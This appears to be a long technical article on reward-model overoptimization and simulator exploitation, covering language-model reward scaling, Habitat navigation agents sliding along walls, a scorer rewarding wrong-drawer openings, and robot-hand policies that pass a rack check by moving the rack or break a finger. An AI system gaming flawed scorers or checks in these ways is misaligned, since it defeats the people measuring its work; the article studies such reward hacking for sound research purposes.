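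Later work on language models has extended the original result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used up to 300,000 comparisons, found that the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Each tenfold increase in data therefore added slightly less than the one before. The paper's theory also implies that ten times as many comparisons justify at most about ten times as many candidates in best-of-N selection.

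### How much a faulty scorer can cost

The curves show average results. Bakshi and Bose also give a short proof that there is a limit to the harm search can do when it chooses among a given set of plans.

Suppose the planner starts with equal weights on its N plans and then multiplies the weight of plan i by wᵢ. The total weight stays the same, so the wᵢ average 1. Let Jᵢ be plan i's true return, Ĵᵢ its predicted return, and eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ the scorer's error.

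1. The apparent gain from changing the weights is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Ĵᵢ, and the true gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Jᵢ.
2. The difference between these gains is the average of (wᵢ − 1)eᵢ.
3. An error that is the same for every plan cancels out, because the values of wᵢ − 1 average zero. Only the deviations from the average error matter.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of wᵢ − 1 is the distance moved, s. That of the error's deviations is their standard deviation, σ, which is the error spread.

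It follows that

true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ × s

If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). The next table applies the bound to 256 plans, with normally distributed scores (standard deviation 1) and an error spread of 0.5.

| Plans that share the weight | Apparent gain | Distance moved, s | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
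| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| Best 8 | 2.25 | 5.6 | −0.53 |
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 16 | −5.2 |

Averaging the best quarter of the plans is guaranteed to help, but picking the single best plan could do a lot of harm, and the worst case gets worse with more candidates. With 10,000 plans, the best one appears to gain 3.9, but s is 100 and the guarantee falls to about −46.

These are worst cases, much harsher than ordinary noise. The worst case for best-of-N selection occurs when the scorer's error is concentrated on the plan the planner picks, as happens when that plan lies in a high-reward pocket.

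### The chi-squared rule

Standard MPPI weights grow exponentially with a plan's score. Bakshi and Bose prove that the guaranteed gain is largest with weights that grow in a straight line:

wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ)

Plans that score below the cut-off c get no weight, and c is set so that the weights average 1. The planner chooses the temperature λ so that λ × s equals the error spread σ. The method is called the chi-squared (χ²) rule because s² is the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had proposed a χ² penalty for language models. A comparable guarantee based on KL divergence would also require very large errors to be extremely rare.

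If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain. The rule then gives every plan the same weight, so the planner does not search. In the example above, an error spread of 1 would reduce the guaranteed gain for the best 64 plans from 0.40 to −0.46. For the best 128 plans, it would fall to −0.20.

The researchers tested the rule at 2,042 states, using the true error spread. It never chose weights that lowered the plans' average true return. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of the thirteen settings, but its worst loss in each setting ranged from 1.6 to 8 standard deviations. A robot that plans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach a state where hard search causes a loss like this.

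The guarantee covers each choice among plans but not what happens after the 20 steps the planner considers. On the plate task, most of the damage came from those later consequences.

### Estimating the error from 100 pairs

A deployed robot can't calculate the error spread, because nobody knows the true returns of its plans. Disagreement among five scorers can be used to estimate it, but this estimate was too low by a factor of up to 2.8 because the scorers shared mistakes, as world models in an ensemble do.

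Bakshi and Bose instead take 100 pairs of the planner's own plans and have someone rank each pair. If the scorer agrees on a share c of them, and the returns are normally distributed, its correlation with true return is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

The spread of the errors is then √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. If the scorer ranks 75 of the 100 pairs correctly, ρ and the ratio of the two spreads are both 0.71, so the planner can do some searching. With 52 correct, the ratio is 0.998 and the planner hardly searches. With 50 or fewer, it doesn't search at all. With only 100 pairs, c could easily be wrong by five percentage points. Using a cautious lower estimate of c reduces both the losses and the gains.

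In most of the experiments, the pairs were ranked by an *oracle*, a program with access to the true returns, but a real robot would need a person to rank them. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied on the scorer too much and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer in every run.

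The authors called about 70% of these pairs ties, which made the scorer look better on the rest. Correcting for ties restored the first author's result to 10 out of 10. But no such correction can reveal a bias that the scorer shares with the person checking it.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares true returns for several remedies. The cautious ensemble rates each plan by the average of five scorers minus one standard deviation, so plans on which the scorers disagree rate lower.

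| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| χ² weights on the ensemble's average, fixed low temperature | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
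| χ² weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| χ² rule, calibrated by an oracle | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The calibrated rule was the safest and succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. With human labels, it did so by not searching. No method in the table did better than the cloned policy on these two tasks, so an engineer would have been better off without the planner. The rule was also so conservative that it missed some of the available gain on the window task.

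Changing the search method can make the problem worse. *UBP2* (2026) describes a planner that favours plans with uncertain rewards to collect informative labels. Bakshi and Bose built a similar optimistic planner but used it to perform the task rather than to collect labels. It was the strongest planner they tested with the true reward, but with the learned scorer it never succeeded on the plate task and its return was only 68.

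The cautious ensemble worked well only on the drawer with synthetic labels. There the planner reached unfamiliar states on which the scorers disagreed, so the penalty could detect them. When the planner was exploiting noise, the scorers agreed, so the penalty had little effect.

Ensembles have also had mixed results in experiments with language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used labels from a gold reward model and found that taking the lowest score in an ensemble, or penalising disagreement, practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N selection. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and found that ensembles helped but did not eliminate the problem. Policies trained on summarisation still wrote summaries that were too long, because every reward model in the ensemble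 had the same bias. Ensembles did better when their members were trained separately from the start of pretraining, not only in the final stage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large enough ensemble matches the gold reward if its members' errors cancel out on average, but not if the members share a bias.

The most effective remedy on the drawer task was to label the planner's own behaviour. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 comparisons, let the planner search against it, and then used the other 250 comparisons on clips of what the planner did. Hard search now earned 834 instead of 504 with the same number of labels. Adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975, which beat the cloned policy and roughly matched the result from a scorer trained on 2,000 ordinary labels. They tried this on one task and for one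 round. In language models, repeated rounds slow overoptimisation but bring diminishing gains, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### The wrong drawer on a physical robot

Bakshi and Bose used only simulated tasks and small scorer networks, and their human labels came from two people on two tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a related problem when they used larger scorers and a physical robot arm. In that study, the search happened during training, without a planner.

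The arm had to open the middle of three drawers. A general-purpose scorer called Robometer judged from camera images whether the arm had succeeded. Training on these judgments in simulation raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 11 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 14 points and left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged.

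On the physical arm, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training and in 24% after training with Robometer. The success rate also rose, from 11% to 18%, so someone who checked only that rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

Robometer looked accurate in simulation too, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, mainly because most failed attempts barely moved anything and were easy to recognise. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

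Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training, which compares the average score of wrong-drawer attempts with the average for all the policy's attempts. If the wrong-drawer average is higher, training is likely to make that failure more common. Here the wrong-drawer average was 0.61 and the overall average was 0.32. The check, adapted to other tasks where necessary, gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Like the 100 ranked pairs, it tests the scorer on behaviour that the search will choose from.

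They also found a repair that needs no extra labels. After each simulated attempt, the computer puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, redraws the images and scores them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing, because the new images show that drawer as it was before the attempt. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials on the physical arm and kept the improvement in success. The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be used when a robot trains only in the real world.

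## Navigation agents that slid along simulated walls

In most of Bakshi and Bose's experiments, a simulator supplied the "true" returns, so an error in its physics would not have shown up in their results. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues found policies that exploited such an error in Habitat, an indoor simulator used for a navigation competition that year.

In the task, an agent with a camera and a position sensor starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point whose distance and direction it knows. In Kadian and colleagues' version, it can turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

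### Shortcuts through the wall

In the Habitat simulator, an agent that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. After large-scale training, agents used this to take shortcuts, driving into obstacles on the way to the goal and sliding around them. Habitat measured each step as the straight-line distance between the agent's starting and ending positions, so a slide around a corner was counted as a shorter path through the wall.

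Sliding was a deliberate feature that makes a simulated character easier for a person to steer, and several other simulators enable it by default. But the real robot that Kadian and colleagues used, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it when it hits something.

### Nine policies in a scanned room

The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5-by-10-metre room in three layouts and scanned each layout into Habitat. They trained nine policies in other buildings, varying the camera input, the noise in the agent's movements and whether the agent could slide along walls. Each policy then made five trips in each layout, three times each, both on the robot and in the simulated copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

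The table gives each policy's average path score. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, up to 1.

| Camera input | Training conditions | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
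| Depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Depth estimated from colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Depth estimated from colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

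To summarise such results, Kadian and colleagues use the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC), the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. If policy i scores sᵢ in the simulator and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no such relationship.

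With the competition's settings, the SRCC was 0.603 for the path score and only 0.18 for the success rate. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. After the researchers switched sliding off in the test simulator, the SRCC rose to 0.875 for the path score and 0.844 for the success rate. The number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order by path score fell from nine to five, out of 36.

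This repair improved the measurement but not the robots, because the policies had not changed. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and kept the one with the highest correlation, without checking it on other policies. However, the chosen combination differs from the competition's settings only in the sliding rule, and the real robot's behaviour justifies that change independently of the correlation.

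The researchers write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but the averages in the table are less dramatic. The three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, and the other six averaged 0.55. The groups also differed in training noise, so this doesn't show that sliding helped. The dependence on sliding is clearer in simulated tests in a large set of scanned homes, offices and other buildings. There, switching sliding off cut the average score from 0.61 to 0.34 for the three policies trained with it, and from 0.63 to 0.46 for the other six.

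### Choosing a policy by its simulated score

Suppose one policy reaches 95 of 100 simulated goals without touching a wall, and another reaches 98, 40 of them by sliding along walls. On a robot that stops when it hits a wall, the second policy might reach only 58. But the second policy scores higher in the simulator, so an engineer who trained hundreds of policies and kept the top scorer would be selecting for skill at sliding.

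High scores also don't help researchers compare policies when nearly all the policies succeed almost every time, because the small differences between them may be due to chance. Kadian and colleagues add that a simulator with a low SRCC is useless for choosing between policies, even if policies from it do well on real robots on average, because researchers still have to try every change on the robot.

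A simulator can also be badly wrong about policies' success rates and still be useful for ranking them. In *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies stacked dishes successfully in every real trial and a third in 40% of them. Their simulated success rates were 34%, 64% and 0%, respectively. The simulator ranked the third policy last, as it should have, but showed a large difference between the other two, which did equally well in reality.

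### Noise that hides unreliable detail

Engineers can rarely find every fault in a simulator by inspection, so they have looked for general ways to make faults harder to exploit. One is to add noise, which roboticists had tried long before Ha and Schmidhuber did it by raising the temperature in their model of *Doom*.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They measured the noise in the real robot's sensors and motors, then ran the evolution with no noise, with the measured amount and with double that amount. They did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They then put the evolved networks on the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10.

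| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulation without noise, one network steered the robot around the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this route. It then hit obstacles because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

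Too much noise created a different pocket. One light-seeking network used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too weakly to register. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed their readings over the threshold, which drove the robot forward. This happened too rarely on the real robot, which jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

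Jakobi and colleagues had also hoped that extra noise would compensate for whatever the simulator left out, but they call their evidence for this inconclusive. The scores are subjective, and each averages only five networks. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi later proposed a more selective rule of fully randomising every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest.

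Noise can prevent exploits that need precise movements or readings. It probably wouldn't stop agents from sliding along walls, because an agent that hits the wall a few centimetres further along still slides.

### Randomised simulators and the errors they share

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy on many versions of the simulator, each with different settings. The policy has to do well on average across them, so a trick that depends on one setting no longer earns a high average reward. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hope that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variation.

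They applied this to the images but not to the physics. Their network had to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. In each training image they varied the textures, lights, camera position and clutter, using random colours and patterns that looked nothing like a real room. On 480 real webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter. Its error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so it had still partly overfitted to the simulator.

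An agent trained in many versions of a simulator can still gain reward by exploiting a fault that they all share. Suppose an engineer trains a navigation agent in 1,000 versions of Habitat that differ in lighting, furniture and floor friction but all let the agent slide along walls. Sliding is the best strategy in each version and therefore on average.

Varying the collision rule across versions of the simulator would help only if walls stopped the agent in enough of them. Suppose driving around an obstacle scores 0.8 in every version, while cutting the corner scores 1 where the agent slides and 0.2 where it gets stuck. If p is the share of versions with sliding, cutting the corner averages p + 0.2(1 − p), which is higher than 0.8 whenever p is above 75%. For driving around to have the higher average, more than a quarter of the versions would have to stop the agent, and an engineer who knew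 to include those versions could have switched sliding off instead.

The ranges can also exclude the real value. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) reports that if an engineer sets the simulated ground friction too high in every version, a walking robot learns to rely on grip that the real floor doesn't provide. But very wide ranges can make a policy overcautious and slow its training, according to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026). A constructed example in *SPiDR* (2025) shows that even simulators that are all very close to reality can produce a policy that breaks a safety limit.

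### Fitting the simulator to measurements

The remaining general fix is to measure the robot and correct the simulator, which engineers call *system identification*. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) notes that randomising the physics was not enough for some four-legged robots. Researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then randomised only what they were still unsure about.

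Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, compared the approaches on a robot arm that had to throw a ball as far as possible. Ordinary simulators poorly represent the friction and lag in the arm's gears, and a reward for distance encourages a policy to exploit these errors. They sent test commands to the real arm for several minutes and recorded how its joints moved. They then trained a small network to add a correction to each simulated motor's force so that the simulated joints matched the recorded movements.

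The real arm moved unstably under policies trained in the uncorrected simulator or in randomised versions of it, and the policy from the uncorrected simulator failed to throw the ball. Tuning only a few settings, such as friction, produced promising throws in simulation, but these transferred less well to the real arm. The policy trained in the simulator with the learned correction threw furthest in reality and had the smallest *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the physical world respond to the same actions. Fey and colleagues still randomised other properties, such as the ground and the masses of the robot's parts, when they trained the whole four-legged robot.

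Fitting can correct only errors that the measurements cover and the simulator can represent. The correction made the simulated motors accurate, but the simulator did not model the arm's strength, and parts of the real arm failed under the loads of athletic movements. For Habitat, recordings of a robot driving through open space would match the simulator well, so fitting to them would not correct the sliding rule. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying the same commands in the simulator and on the robot and comparing the responses, which would have exposed the fault if even one command had driven the robot into a wall.

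### A cruder simulator that transferred better

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found that more detailed physics gave worse navigation policies, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. They trained policies that choose a walking robot's speed and direction once per second. In the detailed simulators, a controller turned each choice into forces on the leg joints, and the physics engine updated 240 times a second. The crude version didn't simulate the legs and moved the robot directly to where the chosen speed and direction would take it. If that position was inside an obstacle, the robot stayed where it was, so it couldn't slide.

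They then tested the policies on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby. Each row of the table covers 15 real runs, with policies from three training runs each tested on the same five routes. A near-collision means Spot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Simulated success | Real success | Near-collisions per real run |
|---|---|---|---|
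| Habitat, detailed physics | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, detailed physics | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, crude movement | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Adding movement noise measured on the real Spot kept the success rate at 100% and made the routes more direct.

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. First, the crude simulator is much faster. In a comparison on another robot, its policies trained for 500 million steps in three days, while those in the detailed simulator trained for 50 million in seven. Second, policies overfitted to the detailed physics. For one robot, policies trained with Habitat's detailed physics succeeded 50% of the time there but 22% of the time in iGibson, although both simulators use the same underlying physics engine. The experiments don't separate the effect of more training from the effect of having fewer faulty details to exploit.

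The result depends on Boston Dynamics' controller, which makes Spot walk at roughly the speed the policy commands, so the crude model nearly matches the real robot. A policy that has to learn to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, needs the contact forces the crude model omits, and Truong and colleagues say such tasks call for detailed simulators. Leaving out detail does not by itself stop a policy from exploiting the simulator, since Habitat's sliding rule was also a crude simplification.

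### How well simulation predicts real performance now

The most thorough recent test of how closely simulated scores track real ones is *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers robot arms that follow written instructions. Its software turns a short video of a real scene into a simulated copy. *PolaRiS* tested four published policies in six real scenes and their simulated copies, with 20 real runs and 50 simulated ones per policy in each environment. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the six environments, with a low of 0.81.

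An older benchmark called LIBERO had the same problem as the Habitat competition. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90 to 95% of its tasks, but their real-world performance ranged from poor to good.

To get the high correlations, Jain and colleagues first had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so that it was used to simulated images before testing. The correlation was too low to rank the policies without this training, and it fell again when they trained too much. The tasks involved only rigid objects, and they say that PolaRiS does not replace real tests.

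They also found that an open video-generating model ranked policies badly because it often hallucinated when the robot touched objects. Newer video models do much better. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies in a learned video simulator, and their simulated scores had a 0.989 correlation with their real-world scores, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). That paper also describes a method that combines many simulated runs with a few real ones. Where the simulator predicted real outcomes poorly, the extra simulated runs did not make the estimate more precise.

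None of the four policies in the PolaRiS comparison had been optimised for PolaRiS scores, so the correlation shows that the simulator can rank policies that have had no chance to exploit it. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to raise a simulated score in a way that also improves the real robot. An engineer who used PolaRiS scores as a reward, or to select among thousands of candidates, would have to measure the correlation again on the highest-scoring policies.

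## A robot hand that broke its finger on motions learned in simulation

Contact between fingers and objects is hard to simulate, and training can exploit the simulator's errors. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) took policies that a real robot hand had learned from demonstrations and trained them further in simulation. Unrestricted training produced motions that scored well in the simulator but were so forceful on the real hand that they eventually broke a finger. Their method, SCORE (Support-Constrained Off-Domain REinforcement), also trains in simulation but largely restricts the policy to actions that the original policy could already produce.

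### The hand and its base policy

The robot is a LEAP Hand, a low-cost hand with 16 joints, mounted on a seven-joint Franka arm. Ten times a second, the policy receives a depth camera's view of the table and the latest joint positions and actions. It outputs a target position for each of the 23 joints, and a controller pushes the joints towards those targets.

Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks, from lifting a bottle to picking a credit card off a shelf. An operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset performed each task while the robot copied the operator's hand. This produced 890 demonstrations, between 90 and 170 per task. In some, the operator deliberately missed or dropped the object and then tried again.

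For each task, a *base policy* learned to imitate the demonstrations. It is a *flow policy*, which turns a list of random numbers, called *noise*, into an action in a few steps. The view and the noise together determine the action, so changing the noise may change the grasp. Averaged over the tasks, the base policies succeeded in 37.8% of real attempts.

### What unrestricted training learned

The researchers scanned the real objects and built a simulated copy of each scene, in which they varied the objects' positions, size, mass and friction. The reward came almost entirely from completing the task, with small penalties for fast joint movements and abrupt changes of action. For unrestricted training, they used an algorithm called FPO, which adjusts the base policy's own network, and tried 150 combinations of settings.

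In simulation, retraining raised the average success rate from 1.8% to 61.8%. The base policies started so low because the simulated scenes varied more than the real ones. On the real hand, the retrained policies succeeded only 17.8% of the time, less than half as often as the base policies.

The widest gap was in pushing a soft ball into a goal, which succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and 20% in reality. The policy had learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only with simulated contact. On the real robot, this drove the thumb into the table. Another policy twisted a lightbulb so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. A third gripped a bottle with its middle finger bent inwards. On the project's website, Yu and colleagues report that repeated grasps at this force eventually broke one of the hand's fingers.

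### Forces that the simulator gets wrong

A real finger can push on a table but can't pull on it or pass through it, and the forces change abruptly on contact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) explains that simulators solve these constraints only approximately, so two bodies that should only touch overlap slightly. One approximation treats the contact as a spring, so the force is the depth of the overlap, d, multiplied by a stiffness, k.

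The stiffness matters most in a collision. Suppose a fingertip of mass m hits the table at speed v, and the spring absorbs all its energy. Then ½mv² = ½kd², and the peak force is

kd = v√(mk)

If the fingertip has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and hits the table at 1 metre per second, with a simulated stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, it sinks 4.5 millimetres into the table and the force peaks at 22 newtons. If the real finger and table are 100 times as stiff, the same motion produces a peak force of 224 newtons.

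The approximation can be good enough for gentle contact. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) uses it for a hand whose rubber fingertips behave almost like springs under typical forces. But training that rewards only success doesn't keep the forces within that range.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to the simulator's contact dynamics, but they don't isolate the specific error. The reward also contributed, because it didn't penalize force. Even if the simulator had modelled contact perfectly, a policy that damaged the hand while completing the task would have earned nearly full reward. A force penalty might have prevented the broken finger, but it would not have corrected the inaccurate physics that let the hand trap the ball.

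Published measurements would rarely reveal such a problem. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods for training robot hands and found that when papers report how far a hand sinks into an object, they measure it for a planned pose or path, not for the motion the trained policy carries out.

### Penalising differences from the base policy

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty when the policy's actions differ from demonstrated ones. Yu and colleagues tested a version of a method called RialTo, in which the penalty is

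β × (policy's action − demonstrated action)²

averaged over situations from the demonstrations. Here the demonstrations are successful simulated runs by a policy that had learned from the real ones. The researchers tried five values of β on a task that involved pinching and lifting a small cube, and describe the results for four of them.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | The policy failed even in simulation |
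| 100 | The policy learned a dangerous motion, far from the base policy's |
| 10,000 | 60% success on the real hand, compared with 30% for the base policy |
| 100,000 | The policy kept the base policy's failures |

With the best of these strengths, 10,000, the average real success rate across all eight tasks was 26.9%, lower than without any further training. In the ball task, the fingers dragged along the table, damaging the little finger. In a task where the hand had to put a plate in a dish rack, the policy learned to pass the simulator's success check by moving the rack instead of putting the plate in it. It succeeded in 67.5% of simulated attempts and none of the 20 real ones.

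RialTo differs from SCORE in more than its penalty. It first trains a policy that knows the objects' exact positions, then trains another to copy it from camera input, and the copying may have reduced performance. FPO with a penalty is a closer comparison because it starts from the same flow policy as SCORE. The researchers tried 14 strengths of that penalty. Strong penalties prevented improvement, weak ones made little difference, and none did better than no penalty.

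### Choosing the noise instead of the action

SCORE freezes the base policy and trains a small second network, the steering policy, to choose the noise. If some noise makes the base policy pinch precisely and other noise makes it grab clumsily, the steering policy can learn to choose the noise that produces the precise pinch. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduced this technique for robots that practise in the real world, in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. After about 40 practice episodes, their robot arm put a cube in a bowl in 9 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10.

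SCORE moves the training into simulation. The steering policy uses only observations available to the real robot, so it can run on that robot without retraining. A separate network, used only during training, evaluates the policy's progress from the exact positions of the simulated objects.

The full version of SCORE also adds a small correction to the base policy's action, a method from *RFS* (Su, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026). Su and colleagues say the correction lets a policy go beyond its demonstrations, so the full version doesn't stay strictly within the base policy's support. Yu and colleagues call this a soft support constraint, and they also tested a strict version without the correction.

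### A good grasp with 5% probability

Suppose a base policy chooses a careful pinch 5% of the time and a clumsy grab 95% of the time. The pinch works in 95% of attempts and the grab in 30%, both in simulation and in reality. A third action, slamming the hand down, always works in simulation but never in reality. The base policy never chooses it.

One way to limit distance is to let training move at most 20 percentage points of probability between actions. The slam has the highest simulated score, so training moves all 20 points to it.

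| Limit on training | Pinch | Grab | Slam | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 95% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Move at most 20 points | 5% | 75% | 20% | 47% | 27% |
| Stay within the support | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

Loosening the distance limit makes the slam more likely. For the policy to choose the pinch every time, the limit would have to allow training to shift 95 percentage points of probability, and training would then shift all 95 to the slam. The support limit rules out the slam completely and doesn't restrict how often the policy chooses the pinch.

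Some distance limits do rule out the slam. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the base policy keeps it within the base policy's support, but the limit is stricter than necessary. In the example, it would also restrict how often the policy could choose the pinch.

### The proof, and what it assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that limiting how far a new policy is allowed to be from the base policy can make the best policy unreachable. They measure how far apart the policies are with the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Their example is a one-step task where the action is a single number, which the base policy draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An action earns 1 point if it is at least a\*, and 0 otherwise. The distance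 limit is ε, which is less than a\*.

1. An optimal policy always chooses a number of at least a\*, so its average action is at least a\*.
2. The average actions of two policies can't differ by more than the Wasserstein-1 distance between them.
3. Every permitted policy therefore has an average action of at most ε, which is less than a\*, so none of them is optimal.

If a\* is 2 and ε is 0.5, the base policy succeeds 2.3% of the time and the best permitted policy succeeds about 44% of the time. A policy that only has to stay within the support can succeed every time.

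However, a normal distribution gives some probability to every range of numbers, so a support limit rules out nothing in this example, and unrestricted training would have found the same optimum. The proof shows that a distance limit can reduce performance, but it doesn't show that a support limit protects the robot.

For that, the researchers have a second result, which concerns *realisable* policies. A policy is realisable if every combination of state and action that it reaches in the simulator can also occur in reality. The result relies on two assumptions:

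- The simulator ranks all realisable policies in the same order as reality.
- Changing how often a realisable policy takes each of its actions, without adding new ones, always gives another realisable policy.

Training within the support then selects the policy with the highest simulated return. The second assumption implies that this policy is realisable, and the first implies that it is at least as good in reality as any other policy within the support.

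The ranking assumption is very strong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' theorem suggests that almost any simulator error will reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, although it covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. Yu and colleagues cite PolaRiS in support of the assumption, but its correlations were imperfect even for policies that nobody had optimised for its scores.

In SCORE's own results on the cube task, the ranking of the strict and full versions may have reversed between simulation and the real hand. The strict version did slightly better in simulation, at 97.6% compared with 96.6% for the full version, but on the real hand it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, while the full version succeeded in all 20.

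### Results on the real hand

The table gives real-world success rates in per cent. "Correction only" adds a small, bounded correction to each action drawn from the base policy, which is another way to limit distance from that policy.

| Task | Trials per method | Base policy | Unrestricted (FPO) | Penalty (RialTo) | Correction only | SCORE, strict | SCORE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
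| Lift a bottle | 24 | 92 | 50 | 58 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lift a cup | 15 | 47 | 0 | 53 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Pinch a cube | 20 | 30 | 35 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 100 |
| Screw in a lightbulb | 8 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a plate in a rack | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 65 | 90 |
| Pick up a credit card | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Pour a ball into a cup | 9 | 11 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 67 | 89 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 15 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
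| Average of the tasks | – | 37.8 | 17.8 | 26.9 | 59.5 | 79.2 | 89.9 |

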